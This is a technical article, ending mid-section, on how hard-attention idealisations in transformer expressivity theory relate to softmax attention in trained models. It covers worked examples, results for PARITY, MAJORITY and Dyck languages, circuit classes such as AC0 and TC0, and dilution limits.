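# Hard attention in transformer theory and soft attention in trained transformers

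## Soft, unique-hard and average-hard attention

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) as a sequence of vectors, one per position. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and today's large language models still use it. Most of the computation happens at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can see.

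Much of the theory of what transformers can compute replaces that average with a simpler operation called hard attention. A position receives information only from the position with the highest score, or from several positions that tie for the highest score, and every other position has a weight of exactly zero. Trained transformers use soft attention, where every visible position gets some weight, however small. The theorems therefore describe idealised networks, and how far they apply to trained ones depends on the effect of the small weights. Researchers face the same problem when they describe part of a trained model as copying from one particular token.

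### From scores to weights

The unit of attention is the head, and a layer usually runs several heads side by side. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, set out the standard computation. A head has three learned matrices, which turn the vector at each position i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Queries and keys determine how much position i draws from position j, and the value vⱼ is what it draws:

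score: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

weights: (wᵢ₁, …, wᵢₙ) = S(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₙ)

output: cᵢ = wᵢ₁v₁ + … + wᵢₙvₙ

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and S is a weighting function, which turns a list of scores into non-negative weights that add up to 1. A score, unlike a weight, can be any real number. The kinds of attention discussed here compute scores and values in the same way and differ only in S. In models that generate text, a causal mask also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so position i attends only to itself and earlier positions.

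Take one position i and write its scores simply as s₁, …, sₙ. Soft attention uses the softmax function, given here with a temperature τ greater than zero:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))

In exact arithmetic, an exponential is never zero, so every visible position gets a weight above 0, and none gets a weight of exactly 1 unless it is the only one. Computers round, so in practice weights can be exactly 0 or 1. Lowering the temperature τ makes the weights sharper. Ordinary transformers have no temperature setting inside attention, which amounts to τ = 1, but *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, gets the same effect by multiplying the queries by 1/τ. Training can therefore sharpen a head by making its query or key weights larger.

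Hard attention replaces softmax with one of three functions. Let M be the highest score and I the set of positions whose score equals M.

- Leftmost hardmax puts weight 1 on the first position in I and 0 everywhere else.
- Rightmost hardmax puts weight 1 on the last position in I and 0 everywhere else.
- Average hardmax puts weight 1/|I| on each position in I, where |I| is the number of tied positions, and 0 everywhere else.

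Leftmost and rightmost hardmax give unique-hard attention, and average hardmax gives average-hard attention. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), Hahn used "hard attention" for the leftmost version in 2020, while Pérez and colleagues used it for the average version, which Merrill and colleagues later called "saturated". In computer vision, "hard attention" has an unrelated meaning.

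If the query and key matrices are zero, every score is zero, so all visible positions tie for the maximum and the head returns the plain average of their value vectors. In this case, called uniform attention, softmax and average hardmax agree exactly at any temperature.

### An example with a tie

Suppose an attention head can attend to six positions, with the scores and values below. Values in a transformer are vectors, but this example uses single numbers to keep the arithmetic readable. Positions 2 and 4 tie for the highest score.

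| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Residual mass | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Value | 4 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 6 | | |
| Soft, τ = 1 | 0.019 | 0.372 | 0.050 | 0.372 | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.256 | 7.58 |
| Soft, τ = 0.25 | <0.001 | 0.495 | <0.001 | 0.495 | 0.009 | <0.001 | 0.009 | 6.13 |
| Average-hard | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Leftmost-hard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
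| Rightmost-hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The score gap is the difference between the top score and the next distinct score: 3 − 2 = 1. The tie does not make the gap zero, because the gap compares the tied group with the best of the rest. Residual mass is the total weight outside the top-scoring position or tied positions, about a quarter at τ = 1 and just under one per cent at τ = 0.25. (It has nothing to do with the "residual stream", the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.)

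Look at position 5. At τ = 1 it has a weight of only 0.137, but its value is 20, so it contributes 2.74 of the total 7.58, more than a third. A small weight can matter a good deal if it multiplies a large value. We can make this exact. Call the residual mass r, the plain average of the values at the tied positions A, and the weighted average of all the other values B. Softmax gives tied positions equal weight, so

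soft output = (1 − r)A + rB = A + r(B − A)

In the example, A is 6. At τ = 1, r is 0.256 and B is about 12.16, which gives 7.58 again. The distance between soft and average-hard attention is thus r times the distance between B and A. Even a small residual mass can do harm if the remaining values average far from A, while a large one is harmless if they average close to it. An attention map shows only the weights, so it doesn't show how far B is from A.

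### What happens as the temperature falls

Lowering the temperature in the example moves the output from 7.58 to 6.13, and then to 6.0003 at τ = 0.1. The output approaches 6, the average-hard answer, rather than 10 or 2, the two unique-hard answers.

Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(M/τ) shows why. Each position tied for the highest score then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum at every temperature, while any other position contributes exp(−(M − sⱼ)/τ), which approaches 0 as τ falls toward 0. If two positions tie, their weights are equal at every temperature and each approaches one half. Strobl and colleagues describe softmax as a Boltzmann distribution and average-hard attention as its low-temperature limit. When there is no tie, all three hardmax functions coincide, so the limit is also unique-hard attention.

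Sharpness alone therefore can't produce unique-hard attention from a tie. The constructions of Yang and colleagues add a small position-dependent term to the scores. If we add 0.1 times the position number to each score in the example, position 4 scores 3.4 and position 2 scores 3.2, which breaks the tie to the right. But the score gap drops from 1 to 0.2. At τ = 0.25, position 4 gets a weight of only 0.68 and position 2 still gets 0.30, so the head needs a much lower temperature to select position 4 cleanly. We can't simply add a bigger term, because a large enough one would lift position 5 or 6 above both of the original winners.

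Hard attention is a discontinuous function of the scores, whereas soft attention is smooth, so they respond differently to near-ties. If position 4's score in the original example drops from 3 to 2.9, the average-hard output jumps from 6 to 10, because position 2 now has the highest score alone. The soft output at τ = 1 only moves from 7.58 to 7.78. Exact ties between real-valued scores are fragile unless something in the input forces them, such as identical symbols whose scores don't depend on position.

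The altered example also shows what can go wrong with an argmax reading, which means interpreting a head as if it copied only the value at its highest-weighted position. Position 2 is the undisputed winner, so on this reading the head copies a 10. The head's actual output is 7.78, and 61 per cent of its weight lies elsewhere. (More competitors at the same score gap would take away still more, an effect called dilution.)

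### The test tasks

Theorists treat a transformer as a device that accepts some strings and rejects others. They call a set of strings a "language", and they often use the same few languages and small prediction tasks.

- PARITY is the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. Some authors ask for an even number, which makes no real difference. Flipping any single bit changes the answer.
- MAJORITY is the set of bit strings in which more than half of the bits are 1s.
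- Dyck-k is the set of correctly balanced and nested strings over k kinds of bracket. Bounded versions put a limit on how deep the nesting may go.
- In the induction-head task, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. The k-hop version chains k such lookups.
- In the flip-flop task, the input is a list of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read, and at each read the model must output the bit most recently written.

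These tasks need different kinds of attention. For MAJORITY, a head with uniform attention can use the value 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0, so that its output is the fraction of 1s. The model then only has to compare this fraction with one half. A single head that selects one position reads only one bit. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) states more generally that average-hard and soft attention can count because they can attend to several positions, whereas unique-hard attention picks out just one. Flip-flop and the induction-head task need selection, and ties matter in both. In the induction-head task, if the current symbol has occurred five times before, all five occurrences match equally well on content. Average-hard attention would blend the five symbols that came next, but the task requires the one that followed the latest occurrence. Yang and colleagues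 list flip-flops and induction heads as their examples of tie-breaking.

### The classes: star-free, AC0 and TC0

To say how hard a language is, the theory borrows three classes from logic and circuit complexity, each contained in the next.

Star-free languages are those that a regular expression can describe using concatenation, union and complement, without the star operator for unlimited repetition. They are exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with an ordering of positions. "Every a comes before every b" is star-free. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) informally describes the class as able to express the order of events but not periodic counting, which rules out PARITY. Dyck languages of bounded depth are star-free.

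AC0 contains the problems solvable by Boolean circuits of constant depth, with one circuit for each input length and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Neither PARITY nor MAJORITY is in AC0. TC0 adds gates that output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1, and it contains both problems. Constant depth makes these classes a natural match for transformers, which have a fixed number of layers regardless of input length.

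### Why theorists and interpreters both simplify

Researchers study hard attention partly because it is easier to analyse. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, say that softmax is tricky to analyse because of its exponentials, which led researchers to other weighting functions. Another reason is that soft attention doesn't match the problems of interest. Yang and colleagues point out that soft weights suit machine translation, where a target word relates to its source words in a fuzzy way, but are a poor fit for arithmetic, logical reasoning or simulating an automaton, where an intermediate result is either right or wrong. If a head returns 6.13 when the next step of a program needs 6, the error remains unless later layers remove it.

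Unique-hard attention avoids this problem because a head's output is an exact copy of one value. The new vector at a position depends on only two old vectors, the one already there and the one the head selected. For any given input length, the possible vectors form a finite list, which logic can treat as symbols and circuits can encode in bits. The head selects the leftmost position with the highest score, a rule based on comparisons and order, which logic and circuits handle well. Altabaa and colleagues say the tools of logic and automata theory apply because of this discreteness.

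The idealisation is convenient, but that does not show it is accurate. According to Strobl and colleagues, Merrill and colleagues argued in 2021 that average-hard attention realistically approximates trained transformers. Lin and Barcelo, who have contributed to the theory of hard attention, later wrote that it is still unclear whether the theory approximates softmax transformers well.

People who interpret small trained models make the same simplification when they read an attention map. The map is a grid with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it, and brighter cells mean larger weights. It is natural to find the brightest cell in a row and draw an arrow from the supplying position to the receiving one, which amounts to taking an argmax. This makes the model easier to follow. In a model with three layers, one head per layer and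 six visible positions, tracing the last position's output back through the heads gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 routes, each with some weight. Keeping only the brightest cell at every step leaves one route, which a person can check against the input and describe as an algorithm, such as "find the previous copy of this symbol, then take what came after it."

Theorists also sometimes analyse a head by its most-attended token. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) does this under average-hard attention, where a single token has the highest attention score, and proves that the correct output symbol then beats every other by a margin of at least 1. The margin allows for some attention on other tokens, so the proof also holds for softmax, but only for inputs up to a certain length.

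## What has been proved about transformers with hard attention

Theorems about hard attention are either upper bounds or constructions. An upper bound is a claim about every transformer of some type, for instance that none of them recognises PARITY. A construction is one set of weights, worked out by hand, that recognises a particular language. To recognise a language, one fixed transformer must accept every string in the language and reject every other string, at every length, and it gives its answer through the vector at one designated position. Both kinds of theorem concern expressivity, meaning what some setting of the parameters can compute, whether or not training finds it.

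The theorems also depend on their assumptions about masking, position information and numerical precision. Under average-hard attention, changing only the number format can expand the languages a model can recognize from those in a modest circuit class to all languages.

### Hahn's proof for PARITY and Dyck

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first impossibility proofs. Hahn assumes unique-hard attention with ties going to the left, though other tie-breaking rules work too, and allows any position embeddings, any feed-forward functions and vectors of unlimited precision. Even so, no such transformer recognises PARITY or any Dyck language with unlimited nesting depth.

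The answer to PARITY depends on every bit, so a transformer fails to compute it if some bit in some string has no effect on the output. Hahn finds such a string by fixing a small share of the bits in advance. The fraction left free can be any number below 1, such as 0.9. For any unique-hard transformer, there is then a number c, independent of the length n, such that for every sufficiently large n we can fix at most a tenth of the bits and make the output depend on at most c of the others. Once 0.9n exceeds c, at least one free bit has no effect. Flipping it changes the correct answer but not the output, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

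Why can so few fixed bits do so much? Consider a first-layer head at position i. Its score for position j depends on the two symbols and on where they stand. Suppose that, when position i holds a 1, the highest score available anywhere goes to a 1 at position 3. If we fix both of those bits to 1, the head attends to position 3 whatever the rest of the string contains. The losing positions get a weight of exactly zero, so their bits can't affect the head's output at all. (With softmax they would keep some weight, and the argument would stop here.)

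Every position has its own heads, so fixing a separate bit for each head would use up the string. Hahn first fixes positions that are strong candidates for many heads, since each one settles many heads together. Each remaining position is then a strong candidate for only a bounded number of unsettled heads, and Hahn fixes a further small share of the bits at random. Each unsettled head has a list of k strong candidates, and the chance that none of them receives its highest-scoring value falls exponentially with k. Because the heads now share few candidates, the Lovász local lemma, a standard result in probability, guarantees that some choice of fixed bits settles every head.

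Each first-layer vector now depends on a bounded number of input bits. We can therefore treat the first layer as part of the input and apply the same argument to the second, and so on until no attention remains. The bound grows very fast. If each vector depends on c bits before we remove a layer, it depends on at most c(2ᶜkH + 1) bits afterwards, where H is the number of heads. With one head and k = 10, the bound goes from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. (The 10 is only illustrative, since the proof requires k to be large enough.) The theorem applies to sufficiently long strings, and the proof alone rules out very little at ordinary lengths.

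For Dyck-1, the language with one kind of bracket, Hahn fixes the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing brackets, then applies the theorem. The free positions can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, yet the transformer's output depends on only a bounded number of them. This proof does not apply when nesting depth is bounded, because the string begins with n/5 unclosed brackets, where n is its length. Yao and colleagues built unique-hard transformers for Dyck languages of bounded depth.

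Hahn's method doesn't apply to other languages for a similar reason. To recognise the strings that consist entirely of 1s, a head only has to attend to a 0 if there is one. A single 0 forces rejection, so fixing a few bits can settle the right answer, and the output can then be correct without depending on the rest. Hahn's method works on languages where fixing a small share of the symbols can't determine whether a string belongs to the language.

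### The AC0 bound

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved a broader upper bound than Hahn's in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*. They showed that every language that a unique-hard transformer recognises lies in AC0. They restrict the transformer's parts no more than Hahn does, and they allow the input vectors to contain any function of the symbol, its position and the length of the string. PARITY, MAJORITY and the Dyck languages all lie outside AC0, so Hahn's results follow. The proof is also much shorter than Hahn's, because Furst, Saxe and Sipser had done the difficult part decades earlier by showing that AC0 circuits can't compute PARITY or MAJORITY.

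The proof depends on how little information a vector can contain. Hao and colleagues replace each vector with a record of what it was computed from. At the input, the record lists the symbol, its position and the input's length. After each layer, the new record is the old one plus the records that the heads selected. We can recalculate the original transformer's vector from this record, however many decimal places the transformer used.

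For a string of 999 bits and an end marker, each input record takes 22 bits: 2 for the symbol, 10 for the position and 10 for the length. Each layer multiplies the size by H + 1, so with one head the records take 44 bits and then 88. In general, the size is proportional to log n. A truth table for a function of that many bits has only polynomially many rows, and a circuit of depth 3 can implement it. Comparing every pair of scores, finding the leftmost maximum and copying the selected record add a few more levels of gates, so the total depth does not depend on n.

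Such a model can still recognise palindromes. Hao and colleagues do this with two layers of one head each. In the first layer, every position attends to its mirror image, and the feed-forward part marks any mismatch. In the second layer, the head at the end marker attends to the leftmost mismatch, if there is one. On the input abcca, it attends to position 2, where the b differs from the c at position 4, so the transformer rejects. This works because position and length are available and the score function may be any function of them.

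*Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser version of MAJORITY to show that unique-hard transformers cannot recognize every language in AC0. Some AC0 circuits accept every string with at least two thirds 1s and reject every string with at most one third, and may accept or reject the strings in between. No unique-hard transformer agrees with these circuits on every string. By Hahn's theorem, we can fix a tenth of the input bits so that the transformer's output depends on only c others. Once we fix those c as well, the output stays the same whatever the remaining bits are. But the circuits reject if we set all the remaining bits to 0 and accept if we set them all to 1.

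### Masked transformers and the star-free languages

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) removes position embeddings, so all information about order comes from a strict mask. The mask lets each position attend only to earlier positions, or only to later ones, and never to itself. These transformers recognise all the star-free languages and no others, so the theorem includes both a construction and an upper bound.

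The construction uses linear temporal logic, whose formulas are true or false at each position of a string. Kamp showed in 1968 that this logic is equivalent to first-order logic with an ordering of positions, so it defines exactly the star-free languages. Its main backward-looking operator is "since". The formula "φ since ψ" is true at position i if ψ is true at some earlier position j and φ is true at every position strictly between j and i.

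For strings over a, b and #, we can evaluate the formula "b since #" at the last position by scanning left from there until we find a symbol other than b. The formula is true if that symbol is # and false if it is a. If every symbol is b, the formula is false.

An attention head can do this in one step. For "φ since ψ", it must attend to the rightmost earlier position where φ is false or ψ is true, and return the truth value of ψ there. A score of 1 marks the positions that meet the condition, and every other position scores 0. The value is 1 where ψ is true and 0 elsewhere. Here are the scores and values for the last position of two strings:

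| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | a | # | b | b | # |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | masked |
| Value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | masked |
| Second string | # | a | b | b | # |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | masked |
| Value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | masked |

Positions 1 and 2 tie in both strings, and rightmost tie-breaking selects position 2. The head returns 1 for the first string, where the formula is true, and 0 for the second, where it is false. If no earlier position meets the condition, all the scores tie at 0 and the head selects a position where ψ is false, so it correctly returns 0. Position 1 has nothing to attend to, so the feed-forward part supplies "false" by default.

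Feed-forward layers compute "and", "or" and "not", and a "since" nested inside another needs its own attention layer. The logic also has a forward-looking operator, "until", but "since" is enough when the transformer gives its answer at the last position. Transformers whose heads attend only to strictly earlier positions and break ties to the right can therefore recognise every star-free language.

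Yang and colleagues prove the upper bound by counting the possible vectors. Without position embeddings, a two-symbol alphabet gives two possible input vectors. Each new vector depends on only two old ones, so there are at most 8 possible vectors after one layer, 80 after two and 6,560 after three, however long the string is. Because the number of vectors is finite, a fixed number of true-or-false statements can describe any vector or score, and the logic can express everything the transformer does. The transformer can't recognize PARITY because PARITY isn't star-free.

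Small changes to the assumptions move the boundary:

- Ordinary transformers let a position attend to itself. In this model that costs some power, because a head can no longer detect whether a symbol repeats. The language of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on drops out.
- Sinusoidal position embeddings with rational frequencies extend the class to all regular languages in AC0, including the strings of a's with even length.
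- Extra layers always help. For every depth k there is a star-free language that needs k + 1 layers.

Palindromes aren't even regular, so the two-layer construction for them depends entirely on the richer position information that Hao and colleagues allowed.

### MAJORITY with average-hard attention

Average-hard attention can do everything that unique-hard attention can. Hao and colleagues show this by subtracting j/N from the score of each position j. This breaks every tie in favor of the leftmost position, and N is large enough that no other ordering changes.

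What average-hard attention adds is counting. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, recognise MAJORITY with one layer and one head, simplifying an earlier construction by Pérez and colleagues. They encode a 0 as the vector (1, 0) and a 1 as (0, 1), and give every position the same score. Take the string 1011001, with three 0s and four 1s. All seven positions tie, so the head returns the plain average:

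(3/7, 4/7)

The difference 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7 is positive, so the transformer accepts. If we change the last bit to 0, the average becomes (4/7, 3/7) and the difference becomes −1/7, so the transformer rejects.

This works in a standard transformer if we set the query and key weights to zero. The difference can be as small as 1/n, so it can be harder to detect in longer strings. Merrill and colleagues therefore pass the pair (difference, 0) through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. In exact arithmetic, and without the small constant that implementations add to the denominator, this turns both (1/7, 0) and (1/700, 0) into (1, −1).

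Suppose a transformer with unique-hard attention does the same seven-bit task with one layer and one head, and gives its answer at position 7. When position 7 holds a 1, some combination of a position and a bit gets the highest possible attention score from there. Suppose that combination is a 0 at position 2. If position 2 does hold a 0, the head attends to it regardless of the other five bits, so the transformer gives the same answer on 0000001, which has one 1, and 1011111, which has six.

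Two heads don't help, because we have to fix at most three bits, and the remaining four can still change the majority. Six heads would be enough, because each could attend to a different one of the other positions and a feed-forward layer could count all seven bits. But those six heads would fail on longer strings. Unique-hard attention can't compute the majority at every length with a fixed number of heads and layers, and Hahn's theorem extends the seven-bit argument to models of any fixed depth.

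### Precision and the TC0 bound

Transformers with average-hard attention can compute MAJORITY, which lies outside AC0, so the proof by Hao and colleagues must fail for them. It fails because its records have only about log n bits. A head that averages may return a different vector for each set of tied positions, and n positions have 2ⁿ subsets, which is too many for a record of that size to distinguish.

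Merrill and colleagues show that the languages an average-hard transformer can recognise depend on the number format. With arbitrary rational numbers, one layer is enough to recognise any language. They represent a 1 at position i by 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th prime, and a 0 by zero. For the string 101, the sum is 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. Since the denominator is 2 × 5, the 1s must be at positions 1 and 3. A single number now contains the entire input, and the feed-forward part can apply any rule to it, even an uncomputable one. Merrill and colleagues use this construction to show that an upper bound needs some restriction on the numbers, not to describe real transformers.

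They restrict values to floats, which they define as fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. The largest denominator in a sum of floats is a common denominator, so denominators don't multiply as they do with primes. If n floats have at most z bits each, their sum needs at most a constant multiple of z bits, plus about 2 log n. If the embedding, scoring and feed-forward functions also lengthen their inputs by at most a constant factor, every vector in the transformer fits in a number of bits proportional to log n. A circuit can then compute the scores, find the maximum, add up the tied values, count the ties and divide. Adding and dividing require gates that count, which TC0 has and AC0 lacks. Every language such a transformer recognises is therefore in TC0.

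### Temporal logic with counting

Barceló and colleagues give a large family of constructions for both kinds of hard attention. They start from temporal logic and add predicates that depend on a position and the length of the string, such as "this position is even" or "this is the midpoint". Unique-hard transformers can recognise every language this logic defines, including all the regular languages in AC0 and the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

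These transformers need no mask. To evaluate "φ until ψ", a head at position i must find the first position from i onwards where φ is false, and return the truth value of ψ there. Barceló and colleagues use the score

cos(π(2⁻ⁱ − 2⁻ʲ)/10) − 10 × [φ is true at j]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty of 10 rules out positions where φ is true. Among the rest, the cosine is highest where 2⁻ʲ is closest to 2⁻ⁱ. Every earlier position is at least 2⁻ⁱ away, while i itself and every later position is closer than that, with the distance growing as j moves right. The winner is the first suitable position at or after i. There is never a tie for the top score, so the same head works under average-hard attention.

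For average-hard attention, Barceló and colleagues add counting to the logic. A formula can refer to the number of positions up to the current one, or from the current one on, where another formula is true. It can compare such counts in a linear inequality or apply any numerical predicate to them. The logic expresses MAJORITY as "the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is positive" and PARITY as "the number of 1s is odd". Average-hard transformers with position embeddings and masking can recognise every language this logic defines, including every language of bit strings in which membership depends only on the numbers of 0s and 1s. Barceló and colleagues present the result for PARITY as new.

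PARITY needs more than an average, because a fraction such as 4/8 doesn't directly show whether the count is odd. A simple way round this is to count with one head and look up the answer with another. Number the positions from 0, add an end marker, and let N be the total. An averaging head returns c/N, where c is the number of 1s. In the next layer, a head gives position j the score

2(c/N)(j/N) − (j/N)²

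which is highest at j = c. The position embedding there can record whether j is odd. For 1011001 we have c = 4 and N = 8, and positions 3, 4 and 5 score 15/64, 16/64 and 15/64. The head selects position 4, finds that 4 is even, and the transformer rejects. This combination of exact averaging and exact selection is what average-hard attention permits and unique-hard attention doesn't.

### Transformers that write intermediate steps

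The theorems above concern transformers that process the input once and then answer. Pérez, Barceló and Marinković studied average-hard transformers that produce intermediate symbols and can attend to them later. Yang and colleagues report that such a model recognises every language in P, the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, if the number of steps may grow polynomially with the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved the matching upper bound, which is that the model recognises only languages in P under the same limit. With no limit on the number of steps, the model can emulate any Turing machine.

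These results are consistent with the circuit bounds, which apply to a fixed number of layers, because each additional step runs all the layers again. Hahn pointed to this difference when comparing the impossibility proofs with the earlier work of Pérez and colleagues. With the additional steps, PARITY becomes easy even with unique-hard attention, provided the model has position information. At each step, the model attends to the next input bit and the last symbol it wrote, then writes the updated parity.

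### Which results carry over to soft attention

| Result | Kind | Mask and position information | Numbers | With soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn: PARITY and Dyck are out of reach | Upper bound | Any position information | Any | False for PARITY |
| Hao and colleagues: within AC0 | Upper bound | Any, including length | Any | False |
| Yang and colleagues: all star-free languages | Construction | Strict mask, no positions | Real | Needs a way to break ties |
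| Yang and colleagues: only star-free languages | Upper bound | Strict mask, no positions | Real | False |
| Merrill and colleagues: MAJORITY | Construction | None needed | Floats | Holds as it stands |
| Merrill and colleagues: within TC0 | Upper bound | Embeddings of limited size | Floats | Proof does not extend |
| Barceló and colleagues: logic with counting | Construction | Positions, length and masks | Real | Needs a temperature that falls with length |

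The upper bounds for unique-hard attention don't carry over to soft attention. Even if soft attention could simulate every hard-attention transformer exactly, that would only show that it is at least as powerful. Carrying the bounds over would require a unique-hard-attention equivalent for every soft-attention transformer, and some have none. The MAJORITY construction is one counterexample, since softmax and average hardmax give the same weights when all scores are equal. Chiang and Cholak (2022) built another in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, a soft-attention transformer that recognises PARITY with perfect accuracy. Hahn had treated soft attention separately, with a weaker lemma about how confident its predictions can be.

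Yang and colleagues point out that although some soft-attention transformers can compute PARITY, transformers don't learn the task in practice. They argue that unique-hard attention, which can't express PARITY, is more realistic in that respect. This may be right, but it is a claim about training, and the theorems don't support it.

Merrill and colleagues can't extend their proof of the TC0 bound to softmax, because the exponential function isn't guaranteed to keep numbers short. Another proof might still work.

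Constructions are easier to transfer because we only need one soft-attention transformer that comes close enough to the hard one. How hard this is depends on ties and score gaps. The two ways of finding a position in temporal logic have opposite problems. The "since" head has a comfortable score gap of 1 but relies on tie-breaking. Softmax at τ = 1 returns about 0.37 for both strings in the table above, and lowering the temperature moves both outputs towards 0.5. No later layer could recover the right answer from that head's output, so the scores must include a term that favours later positions.

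The "until" head has no ties for the top score, but its score gap shrinks very quickly at later positions. If φ is false at both position 10 and position 11, a head at position 10 must separate scores that differ by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. At position 20 the difference is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. For any one length, a low enough temperature will make softmax select the right position, but no single temperature works for all lengths. The lookup head for PARITY has the same problem, but it is less severe because the gap is 1/N².

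## When soft attention can imitate hard attention: results in exact arithmetic

The "until" head and the lookup head for PARITY need ever lower temperatures because their score gaps shrink as the input grows. A head whose score gap stays constant also has trouble imitating hard attention on long inputs, because in exact arithmetic every added position takes some weight from the top one.

### Dilution

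Suppose one position has the top score M and each of the other n − 1 visible positions scores M − g. At τ = 1, softmax gives the top position a weight of

exp(M) / (exp(M) + (n − 1)exp(M − g)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)exp(−g))

With a score gap of 5, each competitor gets less than one per cent of what the top position gets. That is negligible for nine competitors but not for 999:

| Visible positions | Top weight at a gap of 5 | Gap needed for two thirds of the weight |
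|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.5 |

The same position has the highest score in every row, so describing the head by its argmax would give the same description at every length. But at n = 1,000, 87 per cent of the head's weight is on other positions. This is the worst case for a given gap, because competitors that score below M − g receive less weight.

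The last column comes from requiring the top weight to be at least 2/3, which means (n − 1)exp(−g) ≤ 1/2, or g ≥ ln(2(n − 1)). The required gap grows by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. A temperature τ turns a gap of g into g/τ, so a head with a constant gap can keep two thirds of its weight on the top position if its temperature falls like 1/ln n.

*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) contains a similar calculation for a head that looks up the position N/2 places back in an input of length N. Before scaling, the scores differ by at least 1/2. Multiplying them by η = 2 ln((N − 1)(2Nᴷ − 1)) leaves a residual mass of at most 1/(2Nᴷ). For N = 1,000 and K = 1, a factor of about 29 reduces the residual mass to at most 0.0005.

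If a transformer has fixed parameters and bounded vectors, its attention scores can't keep growing with the input length n. They all lie between −B and B for some B that doesn't depend on n, so no position can have an attention weight above exp(2B)/n. Even the weight of the highest-scoring position tends to zero as n grows.

### Hahn's lemma on soft attention

Hahn's Lemma 5, the weaker result about soft attention in the same paper as the PARITY proof, turns this into a limit on whole transformers. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues list its four assumptions:

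1. The transformer uses soft attention.
2. Neither the number of parameters nor their values depend on the input length n.
3. The operations at each position are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a constant multiple.
4. The position embeddings are bounded.

Under these assumptions, changing one input symbol changes the output at any other position by only O(1/n), that is, by at most some constant divided by n. (The changed position can respond more strongly, because it has direct access to its own symbol.)

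To see why, suppose the symbol at position j changes. In the first layer, every other position puts only O(1/n) of its attention weight on j, so its head's output changes by O(1/n), and the feed-forward part multiplies that change by at most a constant. In the second layer, the weight on j is still O(1/n) and the vectors at the other positions have changed by only O(1/n), so the heads' outputs at those positions again change by O(1/n). The constant grows with every layer, but the number of layers is fixed, so the final output at every position other than j also changes by O(1/n).

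Average-hard attention has no such limit. A head can return 1 if a string contains a 0 and return 0 if the string is all 1s, so changing one symbol in a string of 1s changes the output by 1 at any length.

The limit matters because transformer constructions chain modules together. When one "since" formula is nested inside another, the inner module computes a truth value, which the outer head uses as a score that should be 0 or 1. If the inner module returns 0.500 for false and 0.501 for true, the outer head's score gap is 0.001, and it spreads its weight almost evenly. A feed-forward layer could magnify the gap a thousandfold, but its weights are fixed, and an input a thousand times longer would need another factor of a thousand.

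The lemma does allow a transformer to give the right answer by a margin that shrinks as the input length n grows. The standard example is Chiang and Cholak's transformer for PARITY. It is correct at every length, but Yang and colleagues point out that the difference between its outputs for acceptance and rejection approaches 0 as n grows. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) reports that this transformer uses layer normalisation and the position embeddings i/n and (−1)ⁱ.

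A simpler network with the same kind of embeddings, and without layer normalisation, shows how the margin shrinks. As in the lookup construction, positions start at 0, N counts them with an end marker, and c is the number of 1s. Uniform attention supplies c/N and 1/N. At each position j, feed-forward layers then compute

max(0, (c − j + 1)/N) − 2 max(0, (c − j)/N) + max(0, (c − j − 1)/N)

which is 1/N at j = c and 0 everywhere else. They keep this number at even positions and negate it at odd ones. A second uniform head averages the results over all N positions and returns +1/N² if c is even and −1/N² if c is odd. For 1011001, which has four 1s and N = 8, the output is +1/64. For a string of 999 bits it is plus or minus one millionth. The sign is always right, but a later module that expects 0 or 1 can't use the output.

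### Four ways round the lemma

Yang and colleagues identify four techniques that get round the lemma, each of which drops one of its assumptions.

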